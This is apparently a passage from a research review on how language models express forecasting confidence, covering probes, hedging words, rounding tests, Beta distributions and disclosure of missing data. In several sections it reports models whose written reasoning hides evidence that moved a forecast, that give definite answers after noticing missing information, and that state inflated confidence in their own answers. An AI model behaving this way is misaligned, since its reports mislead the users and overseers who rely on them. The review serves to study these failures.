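If a model is right only 70% of the time when it states 90%, it may have no better estimate to give, or its internal activity may contain a better estimate that the stated number distorts. In the second case, developers could try to extract that estimate or train the model to state it.

A language model writes a percentage the same way it writes everything else, by choosing one token (a word or a piece of one) after another. The "73" in a forecast could come from an internal estimate of the odds, or the model could be imitating how people express confidence in similar passages. Much of the evidence comes from trivia and exam questions, but one detailed study examined forecasts.

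### An internal estimate or an imitation

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for confidence in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model trivia questions with its own answers, then asked how confident it was. They focused on the line break just after the answer, which the model processes before it reaches the request for a confidence rating.

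When the researchers copied the activations at that line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the opposite direction raised it. The model had therefore formed something like an estimate before anyone asked for one. This estimate reflected more than the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in its stated confidence, while the activations after the answer explained 38%.

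Some evidence suggests that models also imitate statements of confidence in their training text. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) studied models whose training text is public. For each answer, they retrieved ten training passages that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for confidence and the reply. They estimated which passages had more influence on the stated number. In OLMo2-13B, passages on the subject had more influence only 0.78 times as often as passages about confidence. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the ratio was 1.42. Imitation may therefore be stronger in the 13B model than in the 7B model, although Xia and colleagues warn that influence estimates for single passages are noisy.

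*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that five models overestimated their chances of being right by 20% to 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced of these models but far less overconfident, which suggests that models don't simply copy people's overconfidence. Imitation could still contribute if people sound surer in their writing than they are when asked for a probability.

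The two explanations are compatible. A model could form a rough estimate of its chances of being right, then turn it into a number using habits it learned from text. Its numbers would rise and fall with the estimate but be poorly calibrated.

### Reading a forecaster's activations

Sarfati and colleagues found this pattern in a forecasting model. Their July 2026 study was a collaboration between Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, and Eternis, which developed the forecaster. Goodfire's AI research agent ran the experiments with human feedback, and the authors reviewed its work.

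Their main tool was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. To train one, researchers collect the activations behind many answers and label each answer right or wrong. The probe learns which patterns go with right answers, while the model stays unchanged. The probe can then use the activations behind a new answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right.

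The forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is small by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. It answered 302 questions ten times each, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. Most prompts included news articles. The model reasoned in writing, gave a short answer and stated its confidence in that answer. The sample prompts in the paper describe a Brier-type scoring rule, which penalizes confident errors more than cautious ones.

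The researchers trained probes on all 36 of the model's layers, trying three ways of combining activations across the text. They chose a probe at layer 21 that uses activations from late in the reasoning.

The model was right only 70% of the time when it stated a confidence of about 0.93, and only 44% of the time when it stated 0.75. Its stated confidences below 0.5 were close to calibrated. The probe's estimates stayed near the observed frequencies over the whole range, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated numbers. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so they separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well.

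The stated probabilities therefore preserve the ranking of the answers, and only their scale is distorted. An answer at 0.93 is more likely to be correct than one at 0.75. A reader who knows the model's record can correct the scale, as with Forecaster B earlier, by treating 0.93 as 0.70 and 0.75 as 0.44.

The results for the 8B model don't quite establish Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". The researchers fitted the probe to thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, but didn't correct the model's stated probabilities in the same way. A simple conversion table fitted to the same answers might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also seem to have chosen the probe based on its results on the test questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is.

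Their results for two general-purpose models from the Chinese company Zhipu AI are stronger evidence, because the researchers chose the probes for these models using separate validation questions.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

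The GLM models' stated numbers were badly scaled and ranked answers worse than the probes did. A conversion table can't fix the ranking, because converting 0.93 to 0.70 leaves the order of the answers unchanged. These models' activations seem to contain information about correctness that their stated numbers don't reflect.

The probes read the models' reasoning, which sometimes already contained a draft answer or a probability. Without those runs, the probe's advantage in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (95% interval −0.006 to 0.111). The second interval includes zero, so chance could explain the probe's better ranking for GLM-4.7-Flash.

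The 8B forecaster's ranking was also weaker on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, which differed from its training questions. The AUROC of its stated confidence fell to 0.587, not far above chance. The probe's calibration worsened on these questions too, to an ECE of 0.140, but was still better than the stated confidence's 0.178.

### Where the distortion might arise

Other studies of small models have found similar gaps on factual questions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a probe on the same model reached 0.805. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) argues that, in the models and task it examines, stated confidence works as a yes-or-no check on whether an answer looks plausible and does not measure how sound the steps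 behind it were.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained two simple probes on the activations of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly, and the other predicted the confidence it would state. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and its prediction rises along that direction. The two directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). This suggests that the models compute accuracy and confidence in partly separate ways, but it doesn't prove that stated confidence is unrelated to accuracy, because perpendicular probes can still give correlated predictions.

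How the model was asked for its confidence also mattered. When it rated its confidence without solving the problem, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were partly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, as most forecasting prompts require, the two directions were largely opposed, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

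Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, identified a small set of components that raised stated confidence on wrong answers in two models with 3 billion parameters. Overriding ten of these components in Llama-3.2-3B cut the ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018. A gentler adjustment gave a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146, against 0.161 for the override). The override therefore probably improved calibration partly by making the model's confidence more uniform, which made it less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

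These are all small models, and the Eternis forecasters are also specialised. Researchers outside the leading AI companies generally can't read the activations of the largest models, so nobody has published comparable results for the systems that now match superforecasters. The probabilities that larger models state may match their internal estimates more closely.

### Whether the written reasoning produces the number

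Sarfati and colleagues tested whether the reasoning in a forecast that ends in "so I estimate 70%" leads to that number. They used a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, and inserted an empty reasoning section into its reply to force it to answer at once. They then compared the results with ordinary runs.

The model's confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. On the main test, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90, where 1 would mean they put the questions in an identical order. On two sets of Al Jazeera questions, it was 0.87 and 0.78. The answer the model was forced to give without reasoning matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

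For this model, then, long and careful-looking reasoning is weak grounds for putting more trust in the number. The number still isn't arbitrary, because the model processes the question and articles in the prompt before it writes anything. In the 8B model, probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The result may not extend to systems that search for new evidence as they reason, because their reasoning affects what they read.

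The researchers also tested whether the reasoning shows which evidence mattered. For 354 questions, they removed one news article at a time from the 8B model's prompt, making 1,303 removals in total. For each removal, they compared the average stated probability over three runs with and without the article, and checked whether the reasoning text changed more than it normally does from run to run.

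Removing the article moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning text varied no more than normal, so someone comparing the two explanations would have had little sign that the missing article mattered.

The true share could be lower because stated probabilities vary between runs. Averages of three runs can differ by five points through chance alone, in which case there was no real change for the reasoning to reflect. The measure of change, based on overlapping words and characters, could also miss a small but decisive change in wording.

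The model disclosed its use of planted evidence much more often. The researchers added one misleading article, written by another AI model, to the prompts for 489 questions. The model used the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions. It mentioned the article but did not use its evidence on 14.7%, and used the evidence without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

The 2.5% is a share of all questions and the 23% a share of removals that moved the forecast, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differ, because a model can cite a planted article but has nothing to mention when an article is removed. Its reasoning may therefore indicate fairly well which sources it used, but not how much its forecast depended on each. Citing the planted article also didn't protect against bad evidence, since a reader could have seen where the forecast came from but would have had to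 check the article to discover that it was false.

### How training could make models overconfident

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further to act as an assistant. Much of this later training rewards the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. If raters can't easily check an answer, they may favour one that sounds sure, and the model will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right.

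*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this later training. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, all six became more accurate but worse calibrated. The average ECE rose by 0.131, and putting the questions in chat format added another 0.027. These figures are based on the probabilities the models assigned to each option, not on numbers they stated.

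Stated percentages were poorly calibrated even before the later training, so that training can't be the only cause, though it seems to make the problem worse. On a demanding version of the test, in which Llama 3.1 8B had to rate every option, including the wrong ones, the expected calibration error of its stated percentages was 0.348 before the later training and 0.513 after.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of human preferences, because this later training has several parts. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2025) provides more specific evidence. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' summary, it found that reward models, which score answers in place of human raters during training, often favoured confident answers whether or not they were correct. Reward models learn from human comparisons, so the bias could plausibly come from raters' preference for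 confidence, but it is only indirect evidence of that preference.

Training can also make models underconfident. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents. It suggests that pressure against overconfidence may have led models to avoid stating conclusions that the evidence justified.

The other proposed cause is the right-or-wrong reward that developers often use to train reasoning models. A program checks each answer and awards one point if it is right and none if it is wrong. A wrong answer therefore scores zero whether the model stated 95% confidence or 55%, whereas the Brier penalty would be 0.90 at 95% and 0.30 at 55%. Sarfati and colleagues note that this training can therefore worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

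This explains why such training fails to correct overconfidence, but it explains less well where the overconfidence comes from, because a reward that ignores stated confidence gives a model no direct reason to raise it. The model may already be overconfident from earlier training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* sampled answers to mathematics problems from three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. The confidence values clustered at a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

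Right-or-wrong rewards don't always ruin calibration either. Developers commonly use them for reasoning models, yet on LifeEval, the age-at-death test, reasoning models adjusted their confidence to each question's difficulty far better than ordinary chat models. Developers can also add a reward for calibration. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training cut one model's ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. A later section covers such methods.

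### Confidence in a model's own answers

A model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They presented the same answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message.

The six open models were more confident in answers presented as their own than in answers attributed to the user. On the multiple-choice test, the average difference was 18.1 percentage points when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 points when they chose a label such as "high" or "somewhat low". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11.2 and 22.2 points. The open models' confidence in the four options for a question should add up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as their own, and between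 135% and 243% when they were attributed to the user.

The researchers presented every option as the model's own answer, including ones it would not have chosen, so the extra confidence is not justified by a model's tendency to pick the option it rates most likely. The wording of the request may explain part of the difference, because some prompts asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

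An earlier experiment found a similar effect without asking the model to state its confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it reconsider. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the two options. Seeing its first answer again raised the model's confidence in that answer by 0.21, though this gave it no new information. Across all conditions, the model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when it could not.

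Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the researchers hid the first answer and told the model that another AI system disagreed, the model's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as the other system's stated accuracy justified. Neither experiment used forecasts, but both resemble what happens when a user asks a chatbot to rate or reconsider its prediction. If forecasts behave the same way, the model's confidence will start too high because the prediction is its own, and a sharp drop after the user objects will reflect the objection more than the odds.

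## What hedging words and decimal places convey

A forecaster can express much the same uncertainty as "probably", "about 60%" or "61.8%". Readers have to guess what number "probably" stands for, and they may take the decimal place in "61.8%" as a sign of more knowledge than the forecaster has. Researchers can use past answers to count how often each word accompanies a right answer and to test whether the extra digits improve the forecaster's score.

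### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning

In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had "a fair chance of success". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that the Joint Chiefs had privately put the chance at about 30%, but Kennedy thought the phrase meant favourable odds. Someone who knew how often plans succeeded when the Joint Chiefs gave them "a fair chance" could have interpreted it correctly. A hedge can be useful even if its author uses it in an unusual way, as long as they use it consistently.

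Language models interpret probability words roughly as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people had in earlier studies. The largest disagreement was over "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. But the study tested vocabulary, and a model that defines "likely" sensibly may still use it for answers that are usually wrong.

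Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted a probability to each hedge in GPT-4o's answers to science questions, based on which answers were right. "Very likely" came out at 0.355, although people read it as 0.853. "I think" came out at 0.710, higher than "almost certain" at 0.677. The individual values are shaky because they come from only a few hundred questions, and rare phrases give unstable results. "Likely" came out at exactly zero, which is hard to believe. A more reliable result is that scoring hedges by the probabilities people assign to them separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.41, slightly worse than guessing.

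If models don't use hedging words the way people do, a reader could still learn what each word means for a given model. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven question-answering datasets, including medicine, law and mathematics. For each hedge, they calculated how often answers containing it were right, then used that rate to predict accuracy on new questions. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.082 when the new questions came from the same dataset and 0.177 when they came from a different one. Percentages stated by the same models had an average ECE of 0.166, even though the researchers did not fit them to past answers.

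The ranking of hedges by accuracy also changed with the subject. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, so the phrase that accompanied a model's most accurate answers in one subject often did not in another. Difficulty explains part of the shift, since the accuracy of answers with a given hedge rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset (average correlation 0.76). Answers marked "fairly certain" might be right 85% of the time on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, much as stated percentages drift with difficulty. Stronger models were more consistent, with GPT-4o's error rising only from 0.086 to 0.118 when the subject changed.

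Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, ran a similar test on 13 mostly newer models and 11 datasets, but compared hedges with consistency instead of accuracy. They asked each question several times and measured how often the other replies did not contradict the hedged sentence. A model can repeat the same mistake consistently, so consistency is a weaker guide than accuracy to whether to believe an answer. The pattern was similar, though. Averaged over the 13 models, the error was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

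The models seemed to rank their hedges in a fairly stable order across datasets when Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. When they removed it, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it barely moved for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. For most of these models, then, a reader can probably learn more from whether a sentence contains a hedge than from which hedge it contains.

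Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. People disagree about what "probably" means, but each person uses it fairly consistently, so listeners can learn a colleague's habits. A model has no such personal usage because it learns its hedges from many people, writing in genres with different conventions. In support, the researchers gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect under interrogation. How the models expressed uncertainty, and how well it matched their accuracy, varied widely between roles. The models also tended to favour the hedges most common in public text collections, which is consistent with copying, but the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on those texts.

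Role-play probably exaggerates the variation an ordinary user would see. None of these experiments used forecasts, and the three that fitted values to hedges all prompted the models to hedge. Hedges that a model adds to a forecast unprompted could follow a different pattern. Until someone tests them, a reader who wants to know how often a model's "likely" forecasts come true should keep a separate tally for each subject.

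### Decimal places and the rounding test

False precision is detail that the evidence does not support. A forecast can be falsely precise without being overconfident. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand events a 61.8% chance and 618 of them happen. Those forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but if the events it puts at 60% and 63% also happen 61.8% of the time, the differences between these numbers mean nothing.

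The opposite case, a round number that is far too confident, is common. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence in answers to three sets of questions. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, which it did 42% of the time, and it was right on 85% of those answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of them. For every model, the three most common values made up at least 78% of its replies. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on one dataset and gave exactly 95% more than half the time. When models rate their own answers, their numbers are usually too coarse. Their probabilities for future events may be more varied.

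To test whether extra digits are useful, an evaluator can round a forecaster's past forecasts to the nearest 5 or 10 percentage points and recalculate the Brier score. A worse score means the digits carried information. If the score doesn't get worse, and the record is long enough, the digits carried no information that a reader could use.

"Long enough" is a demanding condition. If a stated probability p is correct, rounding it to r adds (p − r)² to the expected Brier score. Rounding 61.8% to 60% therefore costs about 0.0003. For a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average costs are:

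| Rounding to the nearest | Average cost in Brier score | Independent forecasts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.0008 | about 3,200 |
| 5 points | 0.0002 | about 12,800 |
| 1 point | 0.000008 | about 320,000 |

The last column gives the number of forecasts at which the accuracy lost to rounding reaches twice its standard error. An unchanged score after rounding proves very little on a test with 300 questions. Hardly any forecaster will ever make enough forecasts to show that the ".8" in 61.8% is informative.

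Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts to study what intelligence analysts lose by using words instead of numbers. The forecasts covered 380 geopolitical questions and came from 1,832 people in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The researchers divided the probability scale into two, three or seven equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With seven bins, a forecast of 2% becomes about 7%. The table shows how much this rounding increased the Brier score on average.

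| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Coarse categories discarded the most information from the best forecasters. The superforecasters' average loss overstates their typical loss, because on some questions their original scores were so close to zero that even a small increase was a large percentage. Their median loss with seven categories was 10.2%.

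Friedman and colleagues estimated how many bins each person's record could support, and the average for superforecasters was 11.3. They did not round forecasts to the nearest 5 or 10 points, but rounding to the nearest 10 would keep roughly the same detail, since it allows eleven values from 0 to 100. The true figure may be higher, because the method counted a loss of accuracy only when it was statistically clear, which is harder to show with one person's short record.

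Most of the useful detail lay near 0% and 100%. When forecasts were rounded to seven bins, superforecasters' scores worsened by an average of 86% on their most extreme forecasts and by 2% on those near 50%. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because for a calibrated forecaster, moving a forecast by five points worsens the expected score by about 13% if the forecast was 2%, but by only 1% if it was 45%. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score. Rounding to the middle of a bin makes the most extreme forecasts less extreme, which helps anyone who is overconfident. A better score after rounding therefore doesn't prove that the lost digits carried no information.

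Fine-grained numbers are also weak evidence of a good forecaster. Mellers and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), found that ordinary forecasters favoured multiples of ten and superforecasters favoured single percentage points. But when Friedman and colleagues compared people with similar Brier scores, the forecasts of those who avoided multiples of ten could be rounded as coarsely as everyone else's without losing accuracy.

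Nobody seems to have published a rounding test for models' forecasts. In the closest experiment, Dai and Wang asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, which amounts to steps of five points. After adjustment for difficulty, every model's ratings separated right from wrong answers better on the shorter scale. GPT-5.2's score on this measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 0.82 to 0.89. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse. The results suggest that single percentage points added nothing, although a new scale, unlike rounding afterwards, can also change which number the model chooses.

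Merdjanovska and colleagues found that models lose a little information when they state a round number. Before a model writes "95", it assigns a probability to every possible digit. Averaging over those digits gave Qwen3-32B hundreds of distinct values instead of a dozen or fewer, and raised its AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. The gain in ranking is small, but finer values give a user more choice of cutoff for accepting answers. To reach 98% accuracy on one dataset, a user had to set aside 39.7% of answers when using the stated numbers and 28.1% when using the finer ones.

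Testing one model's forecasts properly would take a longer record than most models have. The ForecastBench entries that Dominus analysed average only about 800 resolved forecasts each. Prophet Arena has enough forecasts, but too few of them are independent.

### Confidence in a probability

A 50% chance that a tossed coin lands heads rests on long experience with coins, while a 50% chance that a newly founded party wins a seat may mean only that the forecaster has no idea. Confidence in the answer is the same in both cases, but the forecaster's confidence in the probability itself differs. Friedman and colleagues also distinguish these two kinds of confidence, and observe that foreign policy analysts often treat them as interchangeable.

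A forecaster can express the difference by giving a distribution over the probability in place of a single number. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, use the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. They behave much like counts of earlier cases that turned out "yes" and "no":

mean = α / (α + β)

variance = αβ / ((α + β)² × (α + β + 1))

The mean is the ordinary forecast. A smaller standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, means the forecast is held more firmly. Dai and colleagues give the example of Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 60%. The table includes these and two forecasts of 50%, and shows how each forecast changes if one more comparable case turns out "no", which adds 1 to β.

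| Distribution | Forecast | Standard deviation | Forecast after one more "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1000, 1000) | 50% | 1.1 points | 49.98% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 28.9 points | 33.3% |
| Beta(30, 20) | 60% | 6.9 points | 58.8% |
| Beta(3, 2) | 60% | 20.0 points | 50.0% |

If both forecasts of 60% are calibrated, each has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, even though one distribution is wider. The width shows how much there is still to learn. If the forecaster could discover the true chance of each event, the expected score would improve by the variance, which is 0.04 for Beta(3, 2) and about 0.005 for Beta(30, 20). A reader therefore has more to gain from researching the first.

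A model can't learn from outcomes alone how wide its distribution should be. Each event happens once or not at all, and under a Beta distribution the chance of "yes" equals the mean. Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2) both have a mean of 0.6, so they get the same score whatever the outcome. Dai and colleagues solved this by also training on human forecasts, using the spread of individual users' forecasts for Metaculus questions and the movement of the price over time for Polymarket questions.

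The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model that reads a question and another model's forecast and produces a blend of five Beta distributions. On 1,614 questions that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026, the means of these blends were more accurate than the original forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score improved from 0.146 to 0.125, still worse than the human crowd's 0.061. When forecasts were ranked by uncertainty, wider distributions from the calibrator went with steadily larger errors, while the forecasting models' own stated confidence was a poor guide to error.

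That last result may only reflect the larger errors of forecasts near 50%. For a given total of α and β, a Beta distribution is widest when its mean is 50%, which is also where even a perfect forecaster expects the largest squared error. A stricter test would compare wide and narrow distributions with the same mean.

The width also doesn't show how much information the forecasting model had. The calibrator's only inputs are the question and the first forecast, and it was trained to set widths from human disagreement. A crowd can agree on a number with very little evidence, or disagree despite plenty of it.

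### Ranges that are too narrow

For a quantity such as inflation or a party's share of the vote, a forecaster can give a range and a level of confidence. About nine in ten ranges given at 90% confidence should contain the outcome. A falsely precise range is too narrow and, unlike a needless decimal place, it is also overconfident. For example, a forecaster whose 90% ranges for inflation are as narrow as 2.1% to 2.3%, and miss half the time, is claiming more detail and more certainty than they have.

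A forecaster could pass a simple count of misses by giving a few absurdly narrow ranges among many absurdly wide ones. Statisticians therefore often use an interval score, where lower is better. It adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, which for 90% ranges is 20 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. If inflation is 1.9%, a range from 2.1% to 2.3% scores 0.2 + 20 × 0.2 = 4.2, while a range from 1.3% to 3.1% scores 1.8. If inflation is 2.2%, the narrow range does better, scoring 0.2 against 1.8.

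Psychologists call excessive certainty of this kind overprecision. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study to compare it in people and language models. Participants report a distribution, and the study measures its mean absolute deviation, the average distance of the possible values from the centre. A reported distribution is overprecise if its deviation is smaller than that of the true distribution.

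The age-at-death experiment by Michael and colleagues suggests what such a comparison might show, although it set the width of each range and asked the models how confident they were in it. The models were far too confident in the narrowest ranges and not confident enough in the widest. If they behave the same way when they choose their own ranges, widening every range by a fixed factor would correct the narrow ones but make the wide ones, which are already too wide, even wider.

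## Whether models notice and report missing data

A hedge or a wide range shows that a forecast is uncertain, while a disclosure of data limits also explains why. To test whether models disclose missing data, researchers remove information from a question and examine the replies. Most of these tests use questions with known answers, and only a few involve forecasts.

### Three conditions for a useful disclosure

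A disclosure is useful if the model notices that evidence is missing, reports the gap to the reader, and adjusts its forecast to account for it. A model can fail at any one of these steps. A model that adds "recent data may be missing" to every forecast reports gaps without noticing them. A model that notices the lack of polls and lowers its forecast, but doesn't mention the gap, gives a reasonable number without telling the reader that one new poll could change it. A model may also report that it has no recent data but still forecast 90%.

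Suppose a model would give the governing party a 90% chance of keeping its majority if recent polls showed it still ahead, and 40% if they showed its lead gone. If the model doesn't have those polls and there is a 70% chance that the party is still ahead, the forecast should be 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40% = 75%. Forecasting 90% amounts to assuming that the missing polls are favourable. In other cases, 90% can be a reasonable forecast without recent data, for example if parties in a similar position keep their majority nine times out of ten. Over many questions, forecasts made without an important piece of evidence should on average be closer to the base rate than forecasts made with it.

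A model can also mistake missing news for reassuring news. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) includes a sample rationale about a company's leadership that reads, "The absence of recent news increases confidence". This inference is sound if the model has searched thoroughly, because press reports often precede a chief executive's departure. But one of the study's prompts supplies no news, and a model given that prompt can't infer anything about the company from the lack of it.

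### Telling an informative disclosure from boilerplate

A ratio of two rates measures how informative a disclosure is:

disclosure ratio = share of forecasts with missing data that carry the disclosure / share of forecasts with complete data that carry it

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a model discloses missing data when data are missing, divided by the rate at which it does so when data are complete. A model with rates of 80% and 20% has a ratio of 4. A model with rates of 95% and 90% has a ratio of 1.06, so it adds the caveat almost regardless of whether data are missing. Multiplying the odds that data are missing before a disclosure by this ratio gives the odds after it. The table assumes that 30% of a model's forecasts lack important data.

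| Disclosure rates (missing, complete) | Ratio | Chance that data are missing, after a disclosure | Chance that data are missing, after no disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| 95%, 90% | 1.06 | 31% | 18% |

The boilerplate caveat gives the reader almost no information about a forecast's quality. Its absence is mildly reassuring, but only 8.5% of that model's forecasts lack it.

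Readers need the disclosure rate and the false-alarm rate as well as their ratio, because a model can have a high ratio and still miss most gaps. For example, a model that discloses 10% of gaps and raises a false alarm in 1% of complete cases has a ratio of 10, but it does not disclose the other 90% of gaps.

### Noticing a gap without reporting it

In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether models notice missing information and whether they report it. The researchers gave two reasoning models questions in mathematics, history, science and medicine that lacked information needed to answer them. An AI judge read each model's written reasoning to see whether the model had recognised the gap, then checked whether the model declined to give a definite answer.

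| Model | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Declined after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| The same, told to check for gaps | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| The same, told to check for gaps | 72.8% | 65.8% | 90.4% |

By default, both models answered anyway in about 60% of the cases where they had noticed the problem. Telling the models to check first whether all the necessary information was present, and to point out anything missing, nearly eliminated this failure but improved noticing much less. The true rates of noticing could be higher, because a model may notice a gap without writing about it, just as its reasoning can omit evidence that influenced a forecast.

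*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the price of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem says that the rate falls to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but never gives the initial rate. Reasoning models often note the omission within a few sentences, then invent a rate and state an exact price. Qwen3-4B gave an answer despite having noted that information was missing more than 40% of the time.

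The cause is probably training on problems that always have an answer, which rewards models for producing one. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) supports this explanation. It compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The reasoning models identified missing information early but were worse at declining to answer.

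Li and Gu then trained Qwen3-4B for ten steps on the payphone problem alone, with a copy of the model instructed to abstain as the teacher. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, and the improvement extended to history and advanced science. When they restored the problem's missing initial rate, the same training produced no improvement. One arithmetic problem could hardly have taught the model to recognise gaps in history questions, so the training probably taught it to act on gaps it could already recognise.

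### How much depends on the instructions

A user's question often has several parts, and the available material may cover only some of them. In the November 2026 pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi tested 30 such cases. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough. The model's reference material may cover only one or two of these points.

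Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts the material did not cover (140 of 196), and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. Mohammadi then added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover something. The rates fell to zero for Claude and 6% for Llama. Under a stricter AI judge, Claude's rates were 85% before the instruction and 2% after.

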